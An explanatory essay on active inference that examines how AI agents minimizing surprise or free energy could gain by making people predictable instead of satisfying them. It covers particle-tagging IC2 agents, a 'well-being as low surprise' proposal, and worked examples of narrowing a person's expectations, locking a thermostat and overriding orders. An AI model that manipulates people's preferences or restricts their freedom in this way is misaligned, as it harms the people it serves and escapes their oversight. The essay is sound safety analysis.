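# Free-energy-minimizing AI and the incentive to make humans predictable rather than satisfied

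## Free energy, surprise and the two ways to lower them

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive, learn and act, and a method for building artificial agents on the same principles. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed the theory from the mid-2000s. Its central claim is that perceiving, learning and acting all reduce one quantity, free energy, which measures how badly the world fits the agent's internal model of it.

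Some researchers see this as a route to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in people's interests. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that infer a person's model of the world, including the person's preferences, and act to fulfil those preferences. It also links the person's well-being to how well the world matches that model. But an AI can improve the fit between a person and the world either by changing the world to suit the person or by changing what the person expects, wants or does, and the mathematics does not always distinguish between the two.

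### Surprise and the models behind it

In this literature, surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an agent's model assigned to what the agent then observed. An outcome assigned a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of 0.01 nats, one at 0.5 has 0.69, and one at 0.01 has 4.61. Lundh (2026), reviewing the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* under the same title, warns against confusing this technical term with the everyday word, since people often welcome pleasant surprises. The technical measure depends only on probability, so a party and a burst pipe that were assigned the same probability have the same surprise.

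Surprise depends on the model as much as on the event. A generative model is an agent's probabilistic account of how hidden causes in the world produce what it senses; formally, a joint distribution p(y, x) over observations y and hidden states x. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads four times in seven tosses. A model with a strong prior belief that the coin favours tails gives that sequence a probability of about 0.00046, while a less committed model gives it about 0.0048. The surprise is therefore 7.7 nats under the first model and 5.3 nats under the second.

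Computing surprise exactly means adding up the probability of an observation over every hidden cause that might have produced it. For a model with 80 parameters of ten possible values each, as de Vries points out, the sum has 10^80 terms. So the agent works with a substitute. It keeps an approximate belief q(x) about the hidden state and scores that belief by its free energy:

F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)] − ln p(y)

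The last term is the surprise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the agent's belief with the one that exact reasoning by Bayes' rule would give. A divergence is never negative, so free energy cannot fall below surprise. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) gives a short derivation. The agent can compute F without knowing that exact belief, because F can be rewritten using only the agent's own belief and its model.

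Lundh repeats a textbook case in which something that looks like an apple turns out to be a frog. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person gives 0.9 to apple and 0.1 to frog, and thinks an apple would jump with probability 0.01 and a frog with probability 0.5. If the object jumps, the surprise is 2.83 nats, because the person's model gave a jump an overall probability of 0.059. Free energy is 4.21 nats if the person keeps the old belief. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, to about 0.85 for frog, it drops to 2.83. It can't go lower, because changing the belief afterward doesn't change how improbable the jump was under the original model. The update does lower the surprise of a second jump, to 0.86 nats.

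Action lowers the other part of the formula, surprise, by changing what the agent observes. In *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*, Parr, Friston and Pezzulo (2023) say that revising beliefs closes the gap between free energy and surprise, while acting lowers surprise itself. For example, a person who feels too warm can accept that the room is hot or open a window.

How far an observation moves a belief depends on precision, the confidence an agent places in a belief or signal. For bell-shaped distributions, precision is the inverse of the variance. If an agent's prior guess is that a room is at 20°C and a thermometer reads 24°C, the combined estimate is 23°C when the thermometer has three times the precision of the guess, and 21°C when the guess has three times the precision of the thermometer. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a game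 like Pong and found that those with too much confidence in their sensors over-trusted noisy readings. The opposite error, too much confidence in prior beliefs, matters more when an agent is dealing with people. An agent that holds its picture of a person with very high precision will hardly revise it when the person departs from it, so the main way left to reduce the mismatch is to act on the person.

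### Why a preference takes the form of an expectation

An agent that only forecast well would never open the window, because it would predict heat, feel heat and register almost no surprise. Designers give it a reason to act by adding prior preferences, which are outcomes the agent treats as probable in advance and therefore acts to bring about. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes a goal in the formal models as a concentration of probability on some states.

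The original argument for this odd-looking move is biological. A fish needs water to stay alive, so a model of what a living fish will sense has to give water a high probability. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) use the example of body temperature in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*. A human at 35°C is "surprised" in the technical sense and has a motive to get warm. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* gives the everyday example of a woman who locks the door because she does not expect to meet an intruder in her kitchen.

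The approach appeals to engineers because it represents both wants and forecasts as probabilities. Choosing an action then becomes a problem of inference, in which the agent can infer which actions would most probably have led to the outcomes it prefers. This differs less from ordinary reward than it sounds. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the approach with reinforcement learning (training an agent to collect reward), acknowledges that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a prior preference, or the reverse. Lundh has a different worry, that values are prescriptions and no prescription can be reduced to a description. Lundh also doubts that a bacterium has beliefs about what is likely.

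"What a person expects" now has two meanings, which creates a practical risk. Consider a commuter with an appointment whose bus runs late nine days in ten. The surprise of a late bus is 0.11 nats under the commuter's forecast, but 3.00 nats under a preference that assigns a probability of 0.95 to arriving in time. An AI that set out to lower this person's surprise would behave very differently depending on which distribution its designers meant.

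### Scoring plans

Free energy concerns observations already made. To choose among plans, an agent needs a score for observations it has yet to make, and active inference uses expected free energy. In the form that de Vries gives, the score of a plan u is

G(u) = D[q(x | u) ‖ p̂(x)] + E[H(y | x)]

where q(x | u) is the agent's forecast of the states the plan leads to and p̂(x) is its preference. The agent favours plans with a low score.

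The first term is risk, the distance between the outcomes the agent expects from the plan and the outcomes it prefers. If the commuter can instead take a train that arrives in time nine days in ten, the train has a risk of 0.02 nats and the bus 2.38.

The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty (entropy, H) about what the agent would observe even if it knew the true state. Suppose a parent can check a child for fever with a hand or a thermometer. A hand that is right 70% of the time has an ambiguity of 0.61 nats, while a thermometer that is right 99% of the time has an ambiguity of 0.06 nats. Other things equal, the agent chooses the thermometer.

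Parr and colleagues also divide the same quantity into two kinds of value, the information a plan should yield and how well its results match the agent's preferences. This division explains why these agents explore. They accept some unpredictability now to avoid worse later, so they switch on the light in a dark room. This is the usual reply to the objection that an agent averse to surprise should sit in the dark.

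*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) interprets the ambiguity term as a preference for states that lead to well-predicted observations. When the hidden state is a person's mood or intention, an AI can reach such states by asking the person a clear question or by keeping them in situations where people nearly always do the same thing, and the term itself does not favour asking.

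### Two agents, two surprises

Murray-Smith and colleagues describe a person and a computer as a pair of active-inference agents, each of which is part of the other's environment. Each has its own model and preferences and reduces its own surprise, partly by acting on the other. Discussions of such pairs easily run together two quantities:

- the AI's surprise about the person: how improbable the person's behaviour was under the AI's model;
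- the person's surprise about the world: how improbable the person's observations were under the person's own model.

Suppose, for example, that a resident expects a warm kitchen at seven in the morning with probability 0.9, and the AI that runs her heating predicts with probability 0.8 that she will leave the thermostat alone. One morning the kitchen is cold and she turns the thermostat up. The table gives her surprise and the AI's for that morning and for four possible outcomes afterwards.

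| What happens | Resident's surprise at the kitchen (nats) | AI's surprise at the resident (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen is cold; she turns up the dial | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| AI learns to predict (at 0.9) that she turns up the dial, and changes nothing else | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| AI heats the kitchen before seven; she leaves the dial alone | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| After weeks of cold she expects it (at 0.9) and leaves the dial alone | 0.11 | 0.22 |
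| AI locks the dial; kitchen stays cold | 2.30 or more | 0.00 |

Heating the kitchen is an example of meeting expectations. It lowers the resident's surprise directly, and it also lowers the AI's, because the AI has little to mispredict when she already has what she wants. Letting her get used to the cold is an example of shaping expectations, and it results in exactly the same surprise values for both of them. Locking the dial shapes her behaviour but not her beliefs. It is the best option in the table for an AI that counts only its own surprise, and one of the worst for the resident.

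The two surprises can also differ in the opposite direction. A reference librarian can serve readers well all day, giving them what they came for, without being able to guess the next request. The readers' surprise is then low while the librarian's is high.

Scoring the kitchen against the resident's preference instead of her forecast helps up to a point. If her preference still assigns warmth a probability of 0.9, a cold kitchen scores 2.30 nats, however used to it she is. But Murray-Smith and colleagues note that preferences can also change over time, and cite agents that learn what to prefer from experience. If a winter of cold mornings leaves the resident content with 17°C, the preference score falls as well, and only a record of who changed, and why, would show what had happened.

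Murray-Smith and colleagues expect a pair of such agents to bring itself into a "mutually predictable region", which they consider an advantage because neither agent then has to model a wide range of outlier behaviour. In the strongest form, called generalized synchrony, the inner workings of each become a function of the other's. Whether this is good for the person depends on whose outlier behaviour disappears. In the same paper, they grant that relieving people of a task also reduces their freedom in that task, and they suggest judging an interaction by how many preferred states it lets people reach and by how many routes. They also argue that curiosity keeps these agents out of a narrow routine. Curiosity does keep the AI exploring, but an AI can be curious about a person while it narrows what the person does. The paper is theoretical and reports no implementations or results, so it does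 not test these expectations.

### The state of the engineering in 2026

Working active-inference systems are still small. Kaul and colleagues report that most agents run in simple worlds with a limited set of discrete states, and that versions for continuous movement are very low-dimensional proofs of concept. Earlier agents for games like Pong played on grids as small as five by six squares. The new benchmark, which describes its bat and ball with 15 numbers, is an advance on these. Da Costa and colleagues point to more impressive results in simulation, such as AXIOM, which learned arcade games within 10,000 steps of play.

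Active inference has been tested on robots for years, but de Vries, who argues for the approach, calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated" because most of its claimed advantages have appeared only in small-scale experiments. Work on interfaces is at a similar stage. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) simulates a person moving a cursor to a target and clicking, and reports that even this elementary system is not straightforward to control. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) places an active-inference program between a simulated user and a robot arm, and the program asks about the user's preferences before the arm moves.

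The strongest AI systems are large language models, and their makers build them differently, by training neural networks to predict text and then adjusting them with further training. De Vries says these models do expert-level work on documents and code while physical robots are far behind, and thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the world-champion humanoid robot football team.

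## An agent that stops whatever it cannot predict

An agent whose only aim was to lower its own surprise could find an empty, unchanging room and stay there. Critics of the free-energy theory call this the dark-room problem. Most animals do not live like that, and the theory has to explain why. The problem is also a practical fault in artificial agents, and one attempt to fix it produced an agent that leaves the empty room, looks for whatever is moving and stops it.

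### The dark-room problem

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the dark-room objection as a three-way conversation. Thornton considers an agent that has no real model of the world and bases the probability of each sensation on how often it has met it. It would do best to shut out its senses or move to the least stimulating place it could find. Friston answers that a dark room has a low H(s), the entropy of raw sensations, but that the theory concerns H(s | m), the average surprise of those sensations under the agent's model m. An animal whose model predicts food, light and company finds the dark surprising and leaves, while cave-dwelling animals stay because their models predict darkness.

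Thornton suspects that this argument is circular. If we can always attribute to an animal some model under which its behaviour lowers surprise, the theory rules out no behaviour. Friston accepts that the principle is a tautology, compares it to the one in natural selection, and says the principle describes living things rather than how to make them.

Sun and Firestone (2020) later revived the objection. They argue that people dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and that it is hard to show that all of this is useful exploration, even in the long run. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply that an agent minimizing expected free energy values information, and that this is enough to make it leave the room. They grant that this may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

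Neither reply applies automatically to a machine, which has no evolutionary history and only the preferences and curiosity that its designers build in. SMiRL (Berseth et al., 2021) rewards an agent for seeing things that resemble what it has already seen in the same episode. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) tested SMiRL in a ten-by-ten maze where nothing moves except the agent. Even at its best, the agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes, because standing still gave it the familiar observations it was rewarded for.

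### Two rooms and two particles

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, wanted an agent that could not make what it sees predictable just by looking away. Their test world, TwoRoom, is a five-by-five grid divided by a wall into two rooms. The left room is empty, and in the right room two particles move around and bounce off the walls. The agent sees only the three-by-three patch of cells around it, as a colour image. At each of 100 time steps it can move in one of four directions, do nothing or "tag", which permanently stops a particle within its view. It gets no points for tagging. A larger version has a 15-by-15 grid, five particles and a five-by-five view.

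The agent learns two policies (rules for choosing actions) that share a model. The model is a neural network that predicts the images and forms a belief about the hidden state of the world, including things out of view. The first policy explores, earning reward wherever seven versions of the model disagree. Its only purpose is to collect experience for the model, which is necessary because an agent that does not know about the particles has no uncertainty about them to remove. The second policy, the one under test, earns more reward the more certain the agent's beliefs are. Both learn by proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes an action more probable when it leads to better results than expected. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each method for five million steps from each of three random starts, then ran 50 test episodes per start, mostly on one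 desktop computer.

The stated objective is to make the agent's belief, averaged over the whole episode, as concentrated as possible. If q_t(z) is the belief about the hidden state z at step t, the average over T steps is

q̄(z) = (1/T) Σ q_t(z)

and the agent should minimize the entropy of q̄. The averaging matters a great deal. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that one particle wanders evenly over eight cells and that the agent does the same thing for the whole episode.

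| What the agent does | Entropy of its belief at one moment (nats) | Entropy of its averaged belief (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks for the particle | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Finds the particle and follows it | 0 | 2.08 |
| Tags the particle and remembers where it is | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes its uncertainty moment by moment has no reason to prefer tagging to following. Averaging over the episode gives it one, because a moving particle spreads the average over every cell it visits, however closely the agent tracks it. Following also works less well with two particles and a small field of view, because the agent can rarely watch both.

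The reward that Rhinehart and colleagues actually used, which they call IC2, is slightly different:

r_t = −D[q_t(z) ‖ q̄(z)]

where q̄ now averages the beliefs so far. It penalizes the distance between the current belief and the average, which over an episode comes to roughly the right-hand column of the table minus the middle one. On that score, never looking does as well as tagging, and only following does badly. IC2 therefore penalizes changes of belief more than it penalizes ignorance. The trained agent went looking all the same. Rhinehart and colleagues credit the part of the reward that favours a broad current belief, which they say encourages exploration.

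The agent's behaviour depended on its objective. The SMiRL agent, which was scored only on what it saw, often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. A second agent was rewarded for information gain, or how much each observation sharpened its prediction of the hidden state. It found the particles and watched them but did not stop them, since a stopped particle yields no more information. The IC2 agent found and tagged the particles.

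The same pattern appeared in two other worlds. In a shooting game, where the agent can remove an unpredictable monster only by killing it, the IC2 agent turned steadily and shot, while the information-gain agent kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view. In a room with a bouncing box, IC2 tended to walk up to the box and freeze it. Another agent, rewarded for both a concentrated average belief and information gain, tended to pin the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing in the gap. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement earned the agent extra information reward. Curiosity therefore preserved some of the box's movement but almost none of its range, which gives some reason to doubt Murray-Smith and colleagues' hope that curiosity will keep predictive agents from narrowing what happens around them.

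### How close this is to expected free energy

IC2 is a reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It does not rank plans by their expected free energy, but it shares two parts with active inference. Its model learns by maximizing a lower bound on the log-probability of the images, which is the same as minimizing free energy. Its reward also has the form of the risk term in expected free energy, D[q(x | u) ‖ p̂(x)], with the sign reversed. IC2 compares the agent's current belief with its average belief so far, instead of comparing the forecast q with the preferences p̂.

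The main difference between active inference and IC2 is the target. In active inference, the designer usually sets the target, p̂, and could give high probability to a room full of moving particles, which would give the agent a reason to leave them alone. In IC2, the target is the agent's own recent past, so the agent is penalized for any lasting change. Some active-inference agents learn their preferences from experience, and their target shifts as IC2's does.

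IC2 also has no ambiguity term, so it does not directly penalize states in which observations are unclear. Only its separate exploring policy searches for information about the world's dynamics, whereas expected free energy includes the value of information in the score of every plan.

Rhinehart and colleagues also contrast their work with Friston's earlier argument that keeping observations predictable limits the disorder of the hidden world too. His proof assumes that states and observations correspond one to one, which is false for any agent with a limited view, such as one that sees nine cells out of 25. The difference between observations and states matters for an AI that deals with people. If its preferences concern the messages it receives, it can satisfy a preference for "no complaints" by closing the complaints line, but that wouldn't satisfy a preference about the state of the people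 themselves.

### Successors in 2024–2026

Later researchers have mostly tried to get exploration and stability from one agent. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that switches between minimizing and maximizing surprise, choosing whichever lets it change the level of surprise more. Furutanpey and Dustdar use a single reward instead. They start from expected free energy, remove the preferences, and keep the information an action yields about how the world works. They then add their own penalty for outcomes that stay random however much the agent learns. The agent should explore until it has nothing left to learn, then favour actions with steady results.

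They tested it in the maze and in a second ten-by-ten world with randomly moving, catchable butterflies. In the maze its success rate peaked at 79% but fell to 4% late in training, as the theory predicts for an agent that has run out of things to learn. In the second world it caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, against 2.71 for SMiRL and 2.29 for a random walker. Furutanpey and Dustdar report that novelty drove the catches, not the penalty on randomness, because each catch changes how many butterflies remain and so produces a situation the agent has seen less often. The curious agent thus caught more butterflies than SMiRL, which is built to minimize surprise. Curiosity does not reliably have this effect, since another curiosity-driven method caught only 1.72.

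Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested active inference itself. Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It loses energy at every step and dies when its energy reaches zero. It can tell whether a source holds food only when standing on it, and elsewhere its readings about that source are random, with even odds. It prefers all living states equally and prefers any of them to death. The agent mostly stayed around one food source. The ambiguity term penalizes a cell away from both sources by 1.39 nats and a cell on a source by 0.69, so the search for clear observations and the need for food both draw the agent to the sources. An agent that maximized empowerment, its influence over what it will observe, behaved much like the active inference agent.

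### An agent that leaves the fence open

Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate their objective with a drawing of an agent that finds a goat and builds a fence around it, so that it always knows where the goat is. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, ran nearly the opposite experiment. Their agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, under which it tries to keep the variety of its future paths as large as possible. It maximizes the expected value of

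Σ γ^t [α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t)]

where the first entropy measures the variety of the agent's own actions, the second measures how many ways the world might go next, and γ discounts the future.

The agent shares a five-by-five arena with a pet that moves at random. A fence down the middle column can block the pet but never the agent, which can open or close it using a lever in one corner. The pet's position is part of the world's state, so β sets how much the pet's freedom counts. The pet has nine possible next positions in the open, an entropy of 2.20 nats, but at most six beside a closed fence, which lowers the entropy to at most 1.79 nats.

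Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged 70 runs of 2,000 time steps at each value. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it had started. The agent valued the lever only as one more thing to do, so it kept opening and closing the fence. With β at 1, equal to α, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time and gave up some variety in its own actions. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism.

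The agent did free the pet, but it would value any other source of randomness equally. In another test, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with β above zero could be drawn into the room, although more far-sighted ones avoided it because they could not reliably get food there. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a reward for surprise favours keeping a random display running although the agent learns nothing from it. The pet also moved at random, so it had no preferred location for the agent to help it reach. Keeping options open can also be dangerous for the one being helped, as when a carer leaves a gate open for a toddler near a road.

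Empowerment comes closer to what people mean by freedom. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a reward based on empowerment as the variety of possible future states minus the variety that remains once the action is known. A pet blown around by the wind would score high on the first part and zero overall. But an AI that maximizes its own empowerment also gains when the people around it become more predictable, because their unpredictability adds to the variety that is subtracted. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents instead act to increase another agent's empowerment. In a simulation with pendulums, this let one agent reach a state it could not reach by acting for itself.

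### From particles to people

Roman Leventov argued in 2022 that active inference formalizes instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An active-inference agent protects itself from surprising shocks by predicting well and by seeking surroundings that are predictable and that it prefers. The theory does not specify how far ahead the agent must look when it scores its plans. The natural period is the agent's whole life, but an AI's life may have no set end, and over an endless future a plan's total score becomes infinite. The agent can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and more accurately, and to carry out its plans more reliably. Those abilities help whatever the agent prefers, so Leventov equates instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy.

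The claimed equivalence is too strong, because expected free energy contains the agent's preferences. Two agents with opposite preferences lower it by doing opposite things. Both still generally benefit from skill and survival, and the rest of the formula favours clear observations and useful information for both. The agent that stayed by its food source fits this weaker claim, although its need for food would have kept it there anyway. Leventov also leaves open whether advanced AI systems must be active-inference agents.

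Whether the move to predictable surroundings becomes a reason to control people depends on what the agent minimizes. Suppose a woman alternates days at home and at the office without exception. An AI that has learned her routine and scores only its forecasts has no surprise left to remove. An AI that scores its averaged belief, as in the stated objective behind IC2, still has 0.69 nats of entropy for her location, and would lower that to zero by keeping her at home. Learning about a person can replace controlling them for the first AI but not for the second, which is penalized even for perfectly predictable changes.

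Particles are also unusually easy to stop. Tagging takes one step and is permanent, and a particle does not resist or leave. A person would do both, and might become harder to predict. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, such an agent among living things might learn to "trap or destroy them" unless it estimated that cooperation would better avoid future uncertainty. That exception protects people only while they can make themselves hard to control, so it weakens as the AI becomes more capable relative to them. The objective itself does not protect them, because it has no term for the surprise or preferences of whatever the agent stops.

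Leventov's own suggestion for alignment is to let an AI perceive the world only through people, for example by talking to them. This could make the problem worse. If the AI had a goal like IC2's, people would be its only source of uncertainty, so all of its incentive to reduce change would be directed at them.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experimental test with people-like agents. The researchers trained an assistant to maximize the empowerment of one simulated user in grid worlds with movable boxes, while a simulated bystander pursued its own goals. They compared the bystander's influence over its future position with its influence under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27–96% of the generated worlds. The assistant was not trained to restrict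 anyone, but its reward did not account for the bystander's loss. The simulated people followed fixed rules and could not learn to push back, so the rates are weak evidence of how often real bystanders would lose influence. With the same layouts, the rate varied dramatically with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

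## A proposal to define human well-being as low surprise

Da Costa and colleagues' 2024 proposal adds a term to an AI's objective for the interests of those it affects, a term the particle-tagging agent lacked. The AI estimates how well a person is doing and acts to keep that person from harm, defined as the person's own surprise. The proposal does not specify how the AI may lower that surprise.

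### Well-being as model evidence

The definition takes one line:

well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

Here d is the data the person has at time t, drawn from what they have sensed, done and thought so far, and P(d) is the probability of those data under the person's own generative model. Statisticians call P(d) the evidence for the model, because a model that gave the data high probability predicted them well. Harm, as defined here, is therefore the same as surprise.

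In practice the AI would minimize free energy, which gives it one harmless way to help. If a person has misread an event, the AI can explain it. This closes the gap between free energy and surprise without changing anything else in the person's life.

Da Costa and colleagues define alignment in the same terms. An AI is aligned with a person if its conduct has high evidence under the person's model. An assistant scores well if it finishes tasks as intended and badly if it acts in unexpected or harmful ways. Because a generative model in active inference contains preferences as well as forecasts, they reason that an AI that learns a person's model also learns how to be aligned with that person.

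To do this the AI must be an empathic agent, which here means only that it models other agents and their mental states. It would observe what a person sees and does, assume that the person acts to minimize expected free energy or some other objective, and infer the model that produces the behaviour. This is much easier if the AI can assume that the person's model resembles its own. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar when they look for the model that best explains a patient's choices. But Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet developed agents that can learn another agent's model when its structure differs from their own, and their treatment of alignment is entirely conceptual.

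### Does low surprise make people better off?

Da Costa and colleagues call the definition fairly established in the active-inference literature, but two of the works they cite for it are more guarded. In *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework* (2022), Smith, Varshney and colleagues call the idea that high well-being is simply low free energy "likely oversimplified" for humans. A person can minimize free energy by adopting whatever belief best fits the evidence, and in some circumstances that belief might be "I am worthless". They also note that nobody had tested whether success in minimizing free energy corresponds to high well-being.

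The experiments that Smith and colleagues review are mixed evidence for the definition. People in learning tasks report more momentary happiness when the chances of reward are stable and more stress when the chances change unpredictably, which fits the definition. But people also report a larger rise in happiness when a reward surprises them more, which is the opposite of what the definition implies. Both findings concern passing moods during laboratory tasks, so they are weak evidence about how well a life is going.

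Smith and colleagues also describe a model of stress habituation, in which some people respond less and less to the same stressor. When no available action brings a person closer to what they prefer, the preference itself can weaken in the model. Suppose someone in an unhappy relationship has a prior preference that assigns probability 0.9 to being treated well and 0.1 to being treated badly. Constant bad treatment then scores 2.30 nats. If the preference flattens to even odds, the same treatment scores 0.69. The stress falls, but the person has stopped expecting anything better and may stay in the relationship. An AI that measured harm by this score would record an improvement.

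Kiverstein and Miller (2023), in *Playfulness and the meaningful life*, link how good people feel to how quickly they reduce prediction error compared with how quickly they expected to. On this view, a low but constant level of error brings no particular pleasure. People at play create uncertainty so that they can resolve it, and filmgoers choose horror films partly to learn how they respond to fear. Kiverstein and Miller argue that people who tolerate uncertainty in safe settings grow in skill and do better over time, while people who cannot tolerate it tend to need control and fall back on habit. An AI that removed every source of surprise would also remove the uncertainty this kind of progress requires. Their argument is theoretical, but it uses the active inference framework, so it cannot be dismissed as misunderstanding the technical meaning of "surprise".

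A defender could reply that long-term surprise is what counts, and that play lowers it by making people more capable. That may often be true, but the definition then depends heavily on how far ahead the AI looks.

### The formal First Law

As an illustration, Da Costa and colleagues turn to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. They write it as an expected free energy in which the only thing the AI cares about is the harm h of one person:

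G(a) = D[P(h | a, d) ‖ P̂(h | d)] + E[−ln P(o | h, d)]

P(h | a, d) is the AI's forecast of the harm h to the person if it takes action a, given the data d so far. P̂(h | d) is the distribution of harm that the AI's designers want, and o is what the AI will observe.

The first term is risk, the distance between forecast harm and preferred harm. Designers could choose a preference that assigns exponentially lower probability to greater harm. A plan with even a modest chance of serious harm would then score badly, which Da Costa and colleagues expect to make the AI cautious.

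The second term is ambiguity, which is low if contentment and distress each produce clear signs.

The AI needs a planning horizon, and in the basic version it uses its estimate of the person's own horizon. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave people unprotected against events they cannot foresee but would certainly mind. When the AI protects many people, the researchers expect it to adopt the longest horizon among them. They also suggest treating each person's harm equally and independently, but they call the choice of a joint preference a complex ethical and societal question.

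Da Costa and colleagues do not program in Asimov's other two laws, which require a robot to obey orders and to protect itself. Both habits should follow from the First Law, because an AI would learn that disobedience usually surprises people and that it can't protect anyone if it has been destroyed. But the AI would disobey even an explicit order if it calculated that doing so would be better for people.

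### Tea, coffee and four dishes

The risk term allows an AI to either meet a person's expectations or change them. For example, suppose a woman expects tea with her breakfast with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.1. Her surprise is 0.11 nats if she gets tea and 2.30 if she gets coffee. The AI that runs her kitchen can keep her surprise at 0.11 nats by serving tea, or by persuading her to expect coffee with probability 0.9 and then serving coffee. Her well-being is the same in both cases under this definition.

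Under the First Law, persuading her to expect something else can even be a better plan than getting her what she expects. Suppose the designers want harm to stay below 1 nat with probability 0.99. She expects tea, but there is none in the house, and a trip to the shop succeeds 80% of the time. Persuading her to expect the coffee already in the cupboard succeeds 95% of the time. If failure means high harm in both cases, the trip has a risk of 0.43 nats and persuasion only 0.04. Serving coffee without persuading her first has a risk of 4.61 nats. The law stops the AI from ignoring her expectations, but it also makes changing them the better plan whenever that is more reliable than meeting them.

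*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs what people want, so a standard based on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish an AI that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. The 2024 proposal has this problem because it takes preferences from the person's current model.

The incentive is stronger for a person with broad tastes. Suppose a man expects each of four dishes at dinner with probability 0.25. Any of them gives him 1.39 nats of surprise, so the AI can't reduce his surprise by choosing among them. If the AI narrows his expectations until he expects one dish with probability 0.97, and then serves that dish, his surprise is 0.03 nats. Suppose also that the narrowing itself causes him 5 nats of surprise in total, through odd messages and missing ingredients.

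| Number of dinners | Total surprise if the AI leaves his expectations alone (nats) | Total surprise if the AI narrows them first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 5.03 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 5.09 |
| 4 | 5.55 | 5.12 |
| 30 | 41.59 | 5.91 |

Narrowing first produces a net reduction in the man's surprise at the fourth dinner, so an AI that plans a month ahead would narrow his meals, while one that plans a single dinner ahead would not. Since the AI adopts the longest horizon among the people it serves, one far-sighted member of a household could lead it to narrow everyone's meals. Narrowing also makes the man more vulnerable to a change in the menu. If the other three dishes now have a probability of 0.01 each, being served any of them when the kitchen runs out of his usual one gives him 4.61 nats of surprise.

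Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general result of this kind for AI systems that maximize reward. They model an AI whose actions can change how a person judges outcomes. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob's original self rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the AI counts each moment by Bob's judgement at that moment, influencing him gives a higher total from the third step on. Their theorem covers simple cases in which the person has two possible states of mind and the change between them is irreversible. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal plan changes the person. The dinners meet this condition if the narrowing is permanent,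 because it brings a one-time loss but a gain of 1.36 nats every evening.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of when a longer horizon helps. Clickbait raises a user's engagement today but erodes trust later, so an AI with a short horizon shows it, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the lost trust and avoids it.

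The strongest defence of the definition is that the gain from narrowing depends on how detailed the man's model is. If his model distinguishes only "a dinner I like" from "a dinner I don't", all four dishes fall in the same category, his surprise is close to zero and narrowing gains nothing. Da Costa and colleagues say that the AI must choose carefully how coarsely it represents a person, and they would choose by evidence, favouring the simplest model that predicts the available data accurately. But that criterion selects the distinctions that help predict someone's behaviour, which may not be the ones he cares about. For example, a man may care a great deal about variety even though his choices are easiest to predict dish by dish.

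If the First Law covers whoever is in the AI's environment, the AI could also lower the average surprise there by getting people with varied habits to leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that a system that recommends content has a similar incentive to drive users away if other types of user are easier to predict. The paper also distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a system discovers and pursues. A system might not show the behaviour in tests, even though its objective rewards it, because short-sighted training can hide the incentive and driving people away may be too hard to learn.

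### Asking people or making them easier to read

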